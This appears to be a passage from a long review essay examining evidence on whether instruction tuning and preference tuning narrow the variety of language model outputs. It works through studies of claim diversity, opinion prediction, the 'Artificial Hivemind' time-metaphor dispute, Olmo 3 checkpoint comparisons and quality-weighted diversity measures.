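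These scores show that long answers leave out many viewpoints, but not that tuning removed them, since the base model might never have expressed them. The coverage argument also can't explain Murthy's colour results, where each answer is a single colour, and it applies poorly to stories, because one long story doesn't contain the other stories a model might have written.

### Counting claims in answers from 27 systems

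Breaking answers into separate claims avoids penalizing a model for putting several claims in one answer. In the example, the effective number of claims is 3 for the base model, 3 for the tuned model that covers everything and 2 for the one that leaves out C. Wright, Masud and colleagues used this approach on a large scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025).

The researchers tested 27 tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to the Berlin Wall. Each model received 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay, both with and without passages from web search. Llama 3.1 70B split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a second model grouped two claims together if each implied the other. Grouping claims by embeddings alone would have been unreliable, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information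 theory" and its negation had an embedding similarity of 0.94.

The score is the effective number of groups. Taking equally many claims from every model would understate the most varied ones, whose rare claims take longer to appear. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂),

where n is the number of claims, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of groups with one and two claims. If a sample of 1,000 claims has 300 groups of one and 100 groups of two, its coverage is about 0.70, so roughly three in ten further claims would be new. They then cut the models' samples down to the lowest coverage that any of them reached.

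For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results averaged 3,110 effective claims, about 19% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples.

Variety rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's score was more than five times GPT-4o's. Giving the models web passages added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 219 higher and large models about 186 lower.

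These results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues compared whole responses by embedding similarity, the effects of model size and web passages disappeared, and so did most of the change over time. Search results were still more varied than the models' responses.

The number of responses works out at one per request in each setting, so the score measures variety across differently worded requests. Its rise over time therefore doesn't show that newer models repeat themselves less when someone asks the same question twice. A model that followed the wording of each request more closely would score higher even if it always gave the same answer to the same request. Newer models may also score higher because they include more detail. The method doesn't check whether claims are true, so some of the small models' advantage may come from mistakes.

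Wright and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show how post-training affected the range of claims. The results are evidence against the idea that each new generation of assistants must be narrower than the last. Applying the same method to repeated answers from matched pairs of base and post-trained models would test the coverage argument much better than comparing whole answers.

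### Opinions, facts and advice

The clearest comparison of base and tuned models on opinions comes from multiple-choice questions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of people's answers, including political surveys, moral dilemmas and factual quizzes. It measures how closely a model predicts the share of people who chose each option. A score of 100 means an exact match, and 0 means no better than assuming all options are equally popular.

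Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss above about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that people split evenly across the options. With two options, 0.8 is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The correlation was strong (r = −0.94), but it uses averages over groups of questions, which hide much of the variation between individual questions.

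This tests prediction, not how much a model's own answers vary. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. A tuned model could correctly predict a split of 60 to 40 and still choose the same option every time someone asked for its own view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* compared the models' own answer distributions with people's on two sets of questions, and nearly all the base models were closer to people than the tuned ones were.

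*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared longer opinion pieces by people and models, but included no base models. It used 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and essays by five leading assistants. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers first reduced each model's essays to one representative argument. The human essays also came from invited contributors, whom the editors may have chosen for their different views. When asked to write a varied set of essays, a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments.

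If a model repeats wrong answers to factual questions as consistently as right ones, users can't detect its uncertainty by asking again. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question from a test built around common misconceptions. For Qwen3 14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after it. The figure after tuning was only 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In a Mistral-based series, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO, but a tuned Llama model from the Tülu 3 series, which had also been through DPO, reached only 0.5%. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and how it was trained. The grouping also relies on shared word pairs, so the results partly reflect wording.

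Some factual requests have many correct answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading assistants ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes and got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. A hundred requests to write about a famous physicist produced only about 6% of the names on Wikipedia's list, with Einstein the most common. These experiments measure coverage of the valid answers but have no human baseline, and most teachers would probably start with Euclid's proof too. They also don't include a base model for comparison.

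There is hardly any separate evidence on advice. The 50 open questions that Lake and colleagues used include one about managing time and another about the greatest woman in history, but the results combine them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models wrote more varied replies than tuned ones in every matched pair on Reddit conversations, which can mix opinions, advice and facts. Karouzos and colleagues' experiments on Olmo 3 include a separate set of prompts about contested values, but these cover opinions rather than advice. Whether tuning makes a model give everyone the same advice about a job or an illness is therefore still mostly a guess based on its answers to other questions.

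## The time-metaphor experiment and its reanalysis

High similarity between a model's answers shows a loss of variety only if the answers would otherwise have been less alike. A dispute about one of the best-known studies in the field centres on how alike they would have been. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models repeat both themselves and each other when they answer open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the 1,250 answers formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

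Almost a year later, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims on new answers and on some of the original ones, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

### Fifty answers to each request

Jiang and colleagues took their requests from WildChat, the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that NoveltyBench draws on. They selected short English requests that allow many good answers, such as a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 requests, and the experiments used 100 of them.

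Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, which removes some rare continuations. Jiang and colleagues converted the answers to embeddings and, for each model and request, averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Even with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, 81% of pairs scored above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8.

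Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result when they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them newer, for metaphors about twelve topics. With the same encoder, the average similarity within a model was 0.805. But they dispute how Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors and what a similarity of 0.8 means.

### One dominant image

The claim about two clusters of metaphors concerns what the answers compare time to, so Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, list the images in each answer. It read 750 new answers and 2,150 of the original ones. This was not an exact recheck, because the original answers it read came from 43 open models rather than the set of 25 behind the main example.

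| | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 closed | 43 open |
| Answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| Answers with a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common image | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
| Answers with a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Different images | 37 | 144 |
| River's share of answers with a single image | 85.1% | 92.0% |

The labels seem reliable for this purpose. A second instance of the labelling model, which saw only the text, agreed with the first on 198 of 200 answers about whether a river was present.

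Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that there is one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones, not two clusters. They acknowledge that the tail is thinner than it looks. In the new data, 26 of the 37 images occur only in the 132 answers that listed several metaphors, all of which came from the same five models. In the original data, 66 of the 144 images come from a single model that answered with brainstormed lists.

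Among the new answers that gave just one metaphor, the effective number of images is 1.86, and two answers picked at random would share an image about 73% of the time. Two equal clusters would give 2 and 50%. So Jiang and colleagues described their example wrongly, but their description understated the repetition.

The new answers varied little in their images but more in what they said about time. Claude Fable 5 also recorded the point each answer made, for instance that no moment can be kept. The answers used the river to make 49 different points, with an effective number of about 15.

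Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for clusters in the embeddings. The original plot shows only two dimensions, which account for 25 to 41% of the variation in the new data, depending on the topic and encoder. Their main test fits different numbers of clusters and penalizes extra ones. It found 22 to 41 clusters for each topic in the new data and 42 for the original answers about time, far more than two. Two other methods gave lower counts, and they found only one to three clusters in subsets of the original answers that were the same size as the new set.

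The image labels are better evidence of how varied the ideas are than any of these counts, which measure it poorly. The main test finds 42 clusters even though nine in ten answers contain a river, so many of the clusters probably differ in wording or length rather than in ideas.

Time was also a favourable choice of topic. Of the twelve topics, it had the highest average similarity between answers from the same model, at 0.854, while food had the lowest, at 0.741. When Claude Fable 5 assigned each answer one main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. But all twelve requests were for metaphors, so the ranking doesn't show how typical time is of Infinity-Chat as a whole. The finding that 79% of averages exceed 0.8 doesn't depend on this example.

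### How similar are two different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests as their null comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison and found a median similarity of about 0.11, with only about one pair in 2,000 above 0.8, so 0.8 looks extreme against that baseline.

But the baseline pairs responses to different requests, such as a blurb for a new religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people's responses to the same request would score far higher just by staying on topic. A better baseline would pair different ideas written for the same request, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief.

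Schaeffer and colleagues built this comparison from the original answers in two ways. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per request and grouped them by core idea. For 50 requests, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings instead. They then measured the similarity between answers from different groups only.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
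|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request and model, from the original study | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A pair above 0.8 may therefore contain two different ideas. Similarity still helps tell them apart, since a pair with the same idea scored higher than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time. But the typical score for pairs with different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 labelled requests, so no single threshold can suit all of them.

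The 20% figure is probably more accurate than the 32%. The first clustering algorithm gave unusable results for 34 of the 50 requests, so Schaeffer and colleagues used another that always made five groups. If a request had fewer than five ideas, this would have split one idea into several groups and made "different" ideas look more alike. However, varying the number of groups hardly changed the median. The labels avoid the problem to some extent, though they cover far fewer requests.

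Some repetition remains under the stricter comparison. The original pairs exceed 0.8 in 61.2% of cases, about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters (32%) and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels (20%). These rates give a rough lower limit on s, the share of original pairs that repeat an idea. Even if all the repeating pairs scored above 0.8, along with 20% of the others, the total share above 0.8 would be s + 0.20 · (1 − s). For this to reach 0.612, s must be at least 0.52, or at least 0.43 if 32% of the others did. A model that chose equally among ten ideas would repeat one in only about a tenth of pairs.

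The calculation is rough because its two figures come from different sets of answers. The 61.2% is Jiang and colleagues' published figure for pairs from the same model under min-p sampling, while the different-idea pairs apparently come from the pooled answers of all 43 models. Answers from one model tend to be phrased alike, so their similarity may exceed 0.8 more often even when their ideas differ, which would make the true ratio smaller. But similarity was at least as high with ordinary sampling as with min-p, which would make the ratio larger. Computing both figures from the same model's answers would remove most of this uncertainty.

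The cross-model result has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If each model's answers formed a separate cluster, all 50 would come from one model. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, they would come from about 22 models, as a random 50 of the 1,250 answers would. Eight is between the two, and no one has established how many writers the 50 would come from if 25 people had answered independently.

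Even pairs with different ideas are an imperfect null. People also repeat each other's ideas, and the river has been a common image for time since antiquity, so requiring every idea to differ could exaggerate the models' loss of variety. The comparison could also understate the loss, because it uses only text by models. If models share a style, their different ideas will look more alike than people's would. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that only human answers to the same requests could settle this. They tried to collect some for three requests, but suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written.

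### Human answers to other requests

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took human answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each one 50 times. Using the same encoder as the original study, they measured an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

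The original baseline was much too low, because human answers to the same request are far more alike than answers to different requests. But even in the fairer comparison, answers from different models are more alike than answers from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more similar than the human average. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently in languages other than English.

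The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters and measured the gap between one model and several people again, using another encoder and a count of shared letter sequences, and the gap hardly changed. They didn't repeat this check for different models, and in Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. There were also too few human answers, about three per request, to estimate how often people would choose the river.

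Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to the reanalysis, although they posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, about a week after the reanalysis appeared. In the limitations section of *Artificial Hivemind*, they concede that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embeddings may miss some of the variation in answers. The two teams disagree about whether better prompts would be enough to restore variety.

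### What a test of tuning would need

Neither study shows whether tuning caused the repetition, because neither compares the same model before and after tuning. Jiang and colleagues list base models and the separate stages of post-training as subjects for future work.

The paper does provide some evidence on how preference tuning might narrow a model's answers. For each of 50 requests, it collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models. The two agreed less closely on answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, preference tuning will favour that answer for no good reason. But the lower agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlations tend to fall when the range of scores is narrower, even if the reward model is just as accurate. The experiment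 also didn't train a model on these scores to see whether its answers became less varied.

Fortier and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison. They ran the 100 Infinity-Chat requests on two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at every stage from SFT onwards. DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed which requests produced the most similar answers, with rank correlations between SFT and later stages of 0.87 to 0.99.

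Fortier and colleagues left base models out of that experiment and tested them on metaphors instead. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prompt, 85% of Olmo 3 7B's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3 8B's compared time to a thief.

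So a base model can be about as repetitive as an assistant when the text resembles an assistant's answer. Some of this repetition may come from instruction data, which was part of the Olmo 3 base model's pretraining. The most common images also differ between the base models, whereas in the original study a river appeared in 90% of answers and a thief in fewer than 5%. The original study used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. But tuning could make models more like each other even if each one was already repetitive.

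A direct test, which is also missing for the lighthouse stories, would give the base model and every later checkpoint the same opening. Researchers would remove incoherent answers, label the images in the rest and report the share of the most common image at each stage. A jump in that share between SFT and DPO would point to preference tuning.

Fifty answers per version would be too few to detect a modest change, because a share near 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 500 answers, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

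Repeating the test on several model families would show whether their answers become more alike at the same stages. The test would also need one answer to the same request from each of several hundred people, supervised so that none of them could use an AI assistant.

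## One model family across fifteen tasks

Settling the dispute over time metaphors requires comparing successive versions of one model. Kirk and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023 by training some of the versions themselves. Three years later, Karouzos and colleagues had a full set of public checkpoints and could cover many more tasks.

### SFT and RLHF on Reddit summaries

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between two summaries and used it for RLHF. For the second task, which was to follow general instructions, they used SFT and RLHF models that the AlpacaFarm project had built from the same base model.

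RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries written from the same prompt, measured by both wording and embedding distance. The clearest figures come from a repeat of the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The mean embedding distance between 16 summaries of one post was 0.45 to 0.50 after SFT and 0.06 to 0.15 after RLHF. The largest model's lexical score fell to 0.07. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06, so this model was writing almost the same summary every time.

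Variety across prompts fell much less. The largest OPT model had an embedding score of 0.73 both before and after RLHF, and the four smaller ones lost between 0.02 and 0.10. Kirk and colleagues regard the small drop in LLaMA as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike whatever the prompt, but the OPT results make that effect look fragile. The researchers also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post. This didn't reduce variety across prompts, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop, although picking from 16 samples presumably optimizes for reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

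When Kirk and colleagues raised the weight β of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1, the summaries became less varied and generally worse, although in theory a higher β preserves more variety. Some of the loss of variety therefore probably comes from how the training proceeds and not from the objective.

These results cover only summaries. Initial tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because the measures suit short texts. Another possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, a tuned model, so the SFT version may already have lost much of its variety. The diversity tests also left out the base model, so they don't measure how much variety SFT removed. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separated variety in next-token predictions from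 variety in finished outputs.

### Thirteen checkpoints and four measures

Karouzos and colleagues started with the base version of Olmo 3 7B. Two lines of assistants come from it, each with checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The Think line reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Six more models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

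Each of these 13 models answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks include stories, contested values, summaries, maths and code, and most have 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

They measured lexical diversity with the length-corrected n-gram score and semantic diversity with embedding distance. They also calculated Vendi scores, but from the same embeddings, so the two semantic measures aren't independent. For logical diversity, a classifier compared sentences in the same position in two answers and estimated the probability that one implies or contradicts the other. The score is

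D = 1 − average of (P(implies) − P(contradicts)).

It is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

Averaged over the 15 tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The table shows the base, final Instruct and final Think scores, in that order, for three of the tasks.

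| Base → Instruct / Think | Stories | Contested values | News summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.54 → 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.41 → 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.08 / 0.09 |
| Effective number, out of 16 | 6.9 → 2.6 / 2.6 | 4.6 → 1.6 / 1.6 | 5.2 → 1.5 / 1.6 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 → 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.48 / 0.59 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 → 1.02 / 1.12 | 1.09 → 0.95 / 1.04 | 1.09 → 0.72 / 0.89 |
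| Wins against the base model | 97% / 97% | 91% / 94% | – |
| Wins against a reference summary | – | – | 27% → 95% / 96% |

### Better stories that are more alike

The base model's stories were the most varied outputs on any task, with an effective number of 6.9 for each WritingPrompts premise. Both final assistants reached 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, which judged quality, preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in just over 97% of comparisons. The assistants' wording became more varied by the lexical measure, although embedding distance fell by 63%. The logical scores stayed above 1, which Karouzos and colleagues take to mean that the stories still differed in what happened.

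The semantic loss was so large that the final Instruct model's 16 stories from one premise were about as far apart (0.202) as its 16 summaries of one Reddit post (0.207). The base model's stories were much further apart than its summaries (0.54 against 0.35).

Sixteen stories that all lay 0.20 apart, with no groups among them, would have an effective number of about 2.7. The assistants' 2.6 therefore doesn't mean that they wrote two or three different stories. They may have written 16 separate plots that share a premise and a manner of telling, or small variations on one plot. Labelling the plots, as Springer and colleagues did for settings and characters, would distinguish these cases.

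The rise in lexical diversity is also ambiguous. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models vary their wording while expressing the same content. But a base score of 0.23 is suspiciously low for stories that differ so much in meaning. A likely explanation is that many of the base model's stories repeated phrases in loops, which adds words without adding new word sequences. Much of the rise would then come from reduced repetition within individual stories, and would be weak evidence about how the wording differs between them. The lexical score fell on XSum, where outputs were much shorter and had less room for such loops.

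If the base model often repeated itself in this way, the 97% win rate was also easy to achieve. It shows that the assistants write better stories than a base model sampled with these settings, which few people would doubt.

Similar caution applies to the logical scores. The classifier would probably count it as a contradiction if a heroine wore a red coat in one story and a blue coat in another, even if the plots were identical. Unrelated sentences would also score near 1. The scores therefore rule out near-identical stories but give little evidence that the assistants kept a range of plots.

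### Contested values and summaries

The prompts about contested values come from PRISM, a dataset for studying how people's preferences about AI answers differ. Embedding distance fell by 78% in both assistants, a larger relative drop than for stories. The logical score fell below 1 for Instruct but stayed above 1 for Think, so Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions reflect different opinions or inconsistency.

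They also don't show which viewpoints disappeared, if any did, because each answer may present both sides of a question, as Llama 2's chat version often did in Lake and colleagues' study. The PRISM result shows that the answers became more uniform, but showing that the assistants impose one opinion would require sorting the answers by the positions they take.

Contested values don't stand out clearly as the area where tuning reduces variety most. Karouzos and colleagues describe the loss in the Think line as steepest on value questions, at 78% for PRISM and 79% for a test built around common misconceptions, but their detailed results show a slightly larger loss on XSum, at 80%. They also class WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, as a test of pluralism, and Think kept 52% of the base model's distance there.

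The XSum figure may reflect the base model more than the assistants. Summaries of one article should differ little, yet the base model's summaries differed more from each other (0.45) than its answers about contested values did (0.41). Its summaries also beat the reference summary only 27% of the time, while those from both assistants did so at least 95% of the time. Some of the base model's outputs were probably not summaries, so losing that kind of variety is an improvement.

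A loss of variety also matters less in summaries than in stories, because a reader usually wants one accurate summary, while someone who asks for several stories wants them to differ. Karouzos and colleagues similarly consider the loss most worrying in creative writing and questions of value, although neither task has the largest percentage drop.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning alone

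The six RL-Zero models wrote stories nearly as varied as the base model's. Their embedding distances ranged from 0.52 to 0.55 and their effective numbers from 6.7 to 7.0. But their stories were hardly better than the base model's, since the judge preferred them only 49 to 55% of the time.

Most of these models were trained with reinforcement learning on maths, code or precise instructions, with no reward for good fiction, and the training seems to have left their storytelling largely unchanged. Their low lexical scores, from 0.29 to 0.40, suggest that their stories had the same repetitive loops as the base model's. These results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning can produce a good storyteller without narrowing its range.

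Where reinforcement learning improved the output, variety sometimes fell and sometimes rose. RL-Zero-General, which was trained on a broad range of prompts, summarized articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with a win rate of 61% against the reference summaries, compared with 48% for the base model, but the effective number fell from 3.2 to 2.3. The version trained on precise instructions satisfied the constraints in a prompt 60% of the time, up from 45%, and its effective number rose from 3.8 to 4.4.

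The six models are too few, and their results too uneven, to establish that more specific rewards reduce variety more, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest. Their evidence is that the model trained on code kept 88% of the base model's average distance, while the one trained on precise instructions kept 99%. But RL-Zero-General, which had the least specialized training, kept only about 87%, the lowest share of the six. The 99% also depends heavily on one coding task, where the distance doubled, and falls to about 93% without it.

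### When the loss occurs

The stage with the greatest loss of variety depends on the line. These are average changes in embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

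The two lines aren't independent, though, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62%. Instruct's SFT therefore restored some variety, and DPO caused the largest drop within Instruct's own training. This fits the explanation about data, since broader examples could widen a model's range. But any further training might also make a narrow model's output more varied, and the comparison can't rule this out.

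Stories also departed from the averages. Both lines had lost about half of the base model's distance by the end of SFT (56% for Think and 49% for Instruct), and DPO removed only another 6 to 9 percentage points. In the 32B OLMo continuations, by contrast, samples from one opening narrowed most at DPO, but that measure covered only style. The large drop from the base model to SFT also includes any change from broken stories to coherent ones, so it may overstate how much SFT narrowed the range of good stories.

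Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the effect of the data more directly, using a different model family. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries. With human-written Reddit summaries and human preferences, the mean distance was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. When the preferred answers were news summaries from a larger teacher model, the distance after methods such as DPO was only 0.07 to 0.08.

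The student models' summaries showed the teacher's habits. About 10% opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argued or advised. The teacher used this stock frame at almost the same rate, but only about 0.2% of human summaries did. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same teacher data kept more variety (0.22 to 0.25), so the training method also mattered.

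This experiment changed both the teacher that wrote the summaries and their subject matter, from Reddit to news, so the teacher may not account for the whole drop. An SFT mixture of human-written Reddit and news summaries gave a distance of 0.31. Still, the result shows that the same preference-tuning method can leave quite different amounts of variety depending on the examples.

### One size, one temperature and one encoder

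Of the 13 models, Karouzos and colleagues retested only the base model at its recommended temperature, which is 1.0 rather than the 0.6 used in the main experiment. Its average distance rose from 0.32 to 0.37, and its effective number for stories rose from 6.9 to 7.9. By this comparison, using 0.6 for every model slightly understates the loss of variety. But the assistants might also have become more varied at 1.0, and the base model's retest used a stricter cut-off on unlikely tokens, which limits the variety that a higher temperature adds. Having the Think models answer without their reasoning didn't restore the average variety.

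The check on length is less convincing. Karouzos and colleagues found that tasks with longer outputs weren't consistently more or less varied, but they averaged the lengths over all 13 models, so we can't tell whether the assistants wrote longer stories than the base model, which could bias a comparison between them. Kirk and colleagues had avoided the instruction-following task partly because RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

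Length also matters because the encoder reads only the first 384 tokens of a text by default, and the stories averaged about 700 words. Unless the researchers changed this setting, two stories with similar openings and different endings would look almost the same, and the measured loss of variety would mainly concern how the stories begin.

All 13 models have 7 billion parameters and come from one developer. A larger Olmo model might lose more variety, as larger models did in Springer and colleagues' experiments. No one has repeated the full set of tasks on another model family with checkpoints after every training stage.

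The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 16 stories at a mean distance of 0.20 are unusually alike. This would be easy to check with WritingPrompts, where many premises have dozens of human stories. Cutting 16 human stories for each premise to the same length and measuring them with the same encoder would show whether tuning took the model's mean distance below the human range or only down towards it.

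## Counting only the outputs that are good enough

Nearly every comparison of base and tuned models has to allow for the base model's broken text. Shypula and colleagues designed an experiment around this problem, using a measure of variety among adequate outputs called effective semantic diversity. Contrary to the usual conclusion, they found that tuned models were more varied than their base models by this measure, and that preference-tuned models were more varied than models that had only been through SFT.

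The experiment covered 19 models built on four base models (Llama 2 7B and 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B). Most of the tuned models came from the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 series, which include separate SFT and DPO versions. The rest were Meta's assistants. The reinforcement learning versions of Tülu had already been through DPO, so comparing them with the SFT versions tests the combined effect of DPO and reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 32 outputs per prompt, in three formats: the request alone, the request with two examples, and the request with two examples that included reasoning.

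### Programs that run and stories that score well

For the programming half, Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 competition problems by removing the goal. A model saw only a function name, a description of the input (such as a list of four numbers) and an example, and could write any program that accepted that input. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a value. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. If 20 of the 32 programs are valid and they behave in eight different ways, the score is 8/32, or 0.25.

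No such test exists for stories. The researchers took 100 premises from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s scores

d = q₁ · q₂ · (1 − s).

Suppose two stories by a base model each have a quality of 0.3, and their similarity is 0.1. The pair scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081. Two stories by a tuned model, each with a quality of 0.9 and with a similarity of 0.6 between them, score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324. The base model's stories would each need a quality above 0.6 to beat that score if their similarity stayed at 0.1.

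### How the result reverses

On stories, the judge's raw difference score fell by 3.60 standard deviations from base to tuned models, but with quality counted, it rose by 1.50. Shypula and colleagues also ran three smaller experiments with ten prompts each. The table gives all the effects in standard deviations.

| | Base to tuned, quality ignored | Base to tuned, quality counted | SFT to preference-tuned, quality counted |
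|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 100 prompts | −3.60 | +1.50 | +1.54 |
| Creative writing, 10 prompts | −3.21 | +0.80 | +0.62 |
| Argumentative writing, 10 prompts | −3.07 | +0.86 | +0.49 |
| Brainstorming, 10 prompts | −3.16 | +1.05 | +0.15 |

Tuned models outperform base models in all four experiments. The advantage of preference tuning over SFT is much smaller in the three follow-ups, and for brainstorming it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

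These standard deviations describe the spread between models and prompt formats, not between stories, so a large effect can be a small difference in score. Lexical diversity, for example, rose by 1.65 standard deviations on the 100 story prompts. But when Llama 3.1 70B received only the request, its lexical score was 96.5 out of 100 before tuning, and the tuned versions scored between 97.7 and 99.1. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they reuse the same four base models in comparisons with the 15 tuned models.

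For programs, preference tuning raised the diversity score that counts validity by 1.34 standard deviations but lowered embedding distance by 1.53. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did, by 1.31 standard deviations. They still scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

This last result bears most directly on whether tuning narrows what a model writes. Preference tuning increased the number of different usable programs, which someone choosing a model may reasonably care about. But the usable programs varied less from one another, as the usual account predicts.

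### Quality counted twice

The appendix gives separate scores for quality and difference, which show how the reversal for stories arises. These are the results for Llama 3.1 when the prompt contained only the request. The last column multiplies average quality by average difference to approximate the result if quality counted once instead of twice.

| | Quality | Difference | Combined score | Quality counted once |
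|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 70B Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 70B Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 70B Tülu 3, final | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 70B Meta assistant | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 8B base | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 8B Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8B Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
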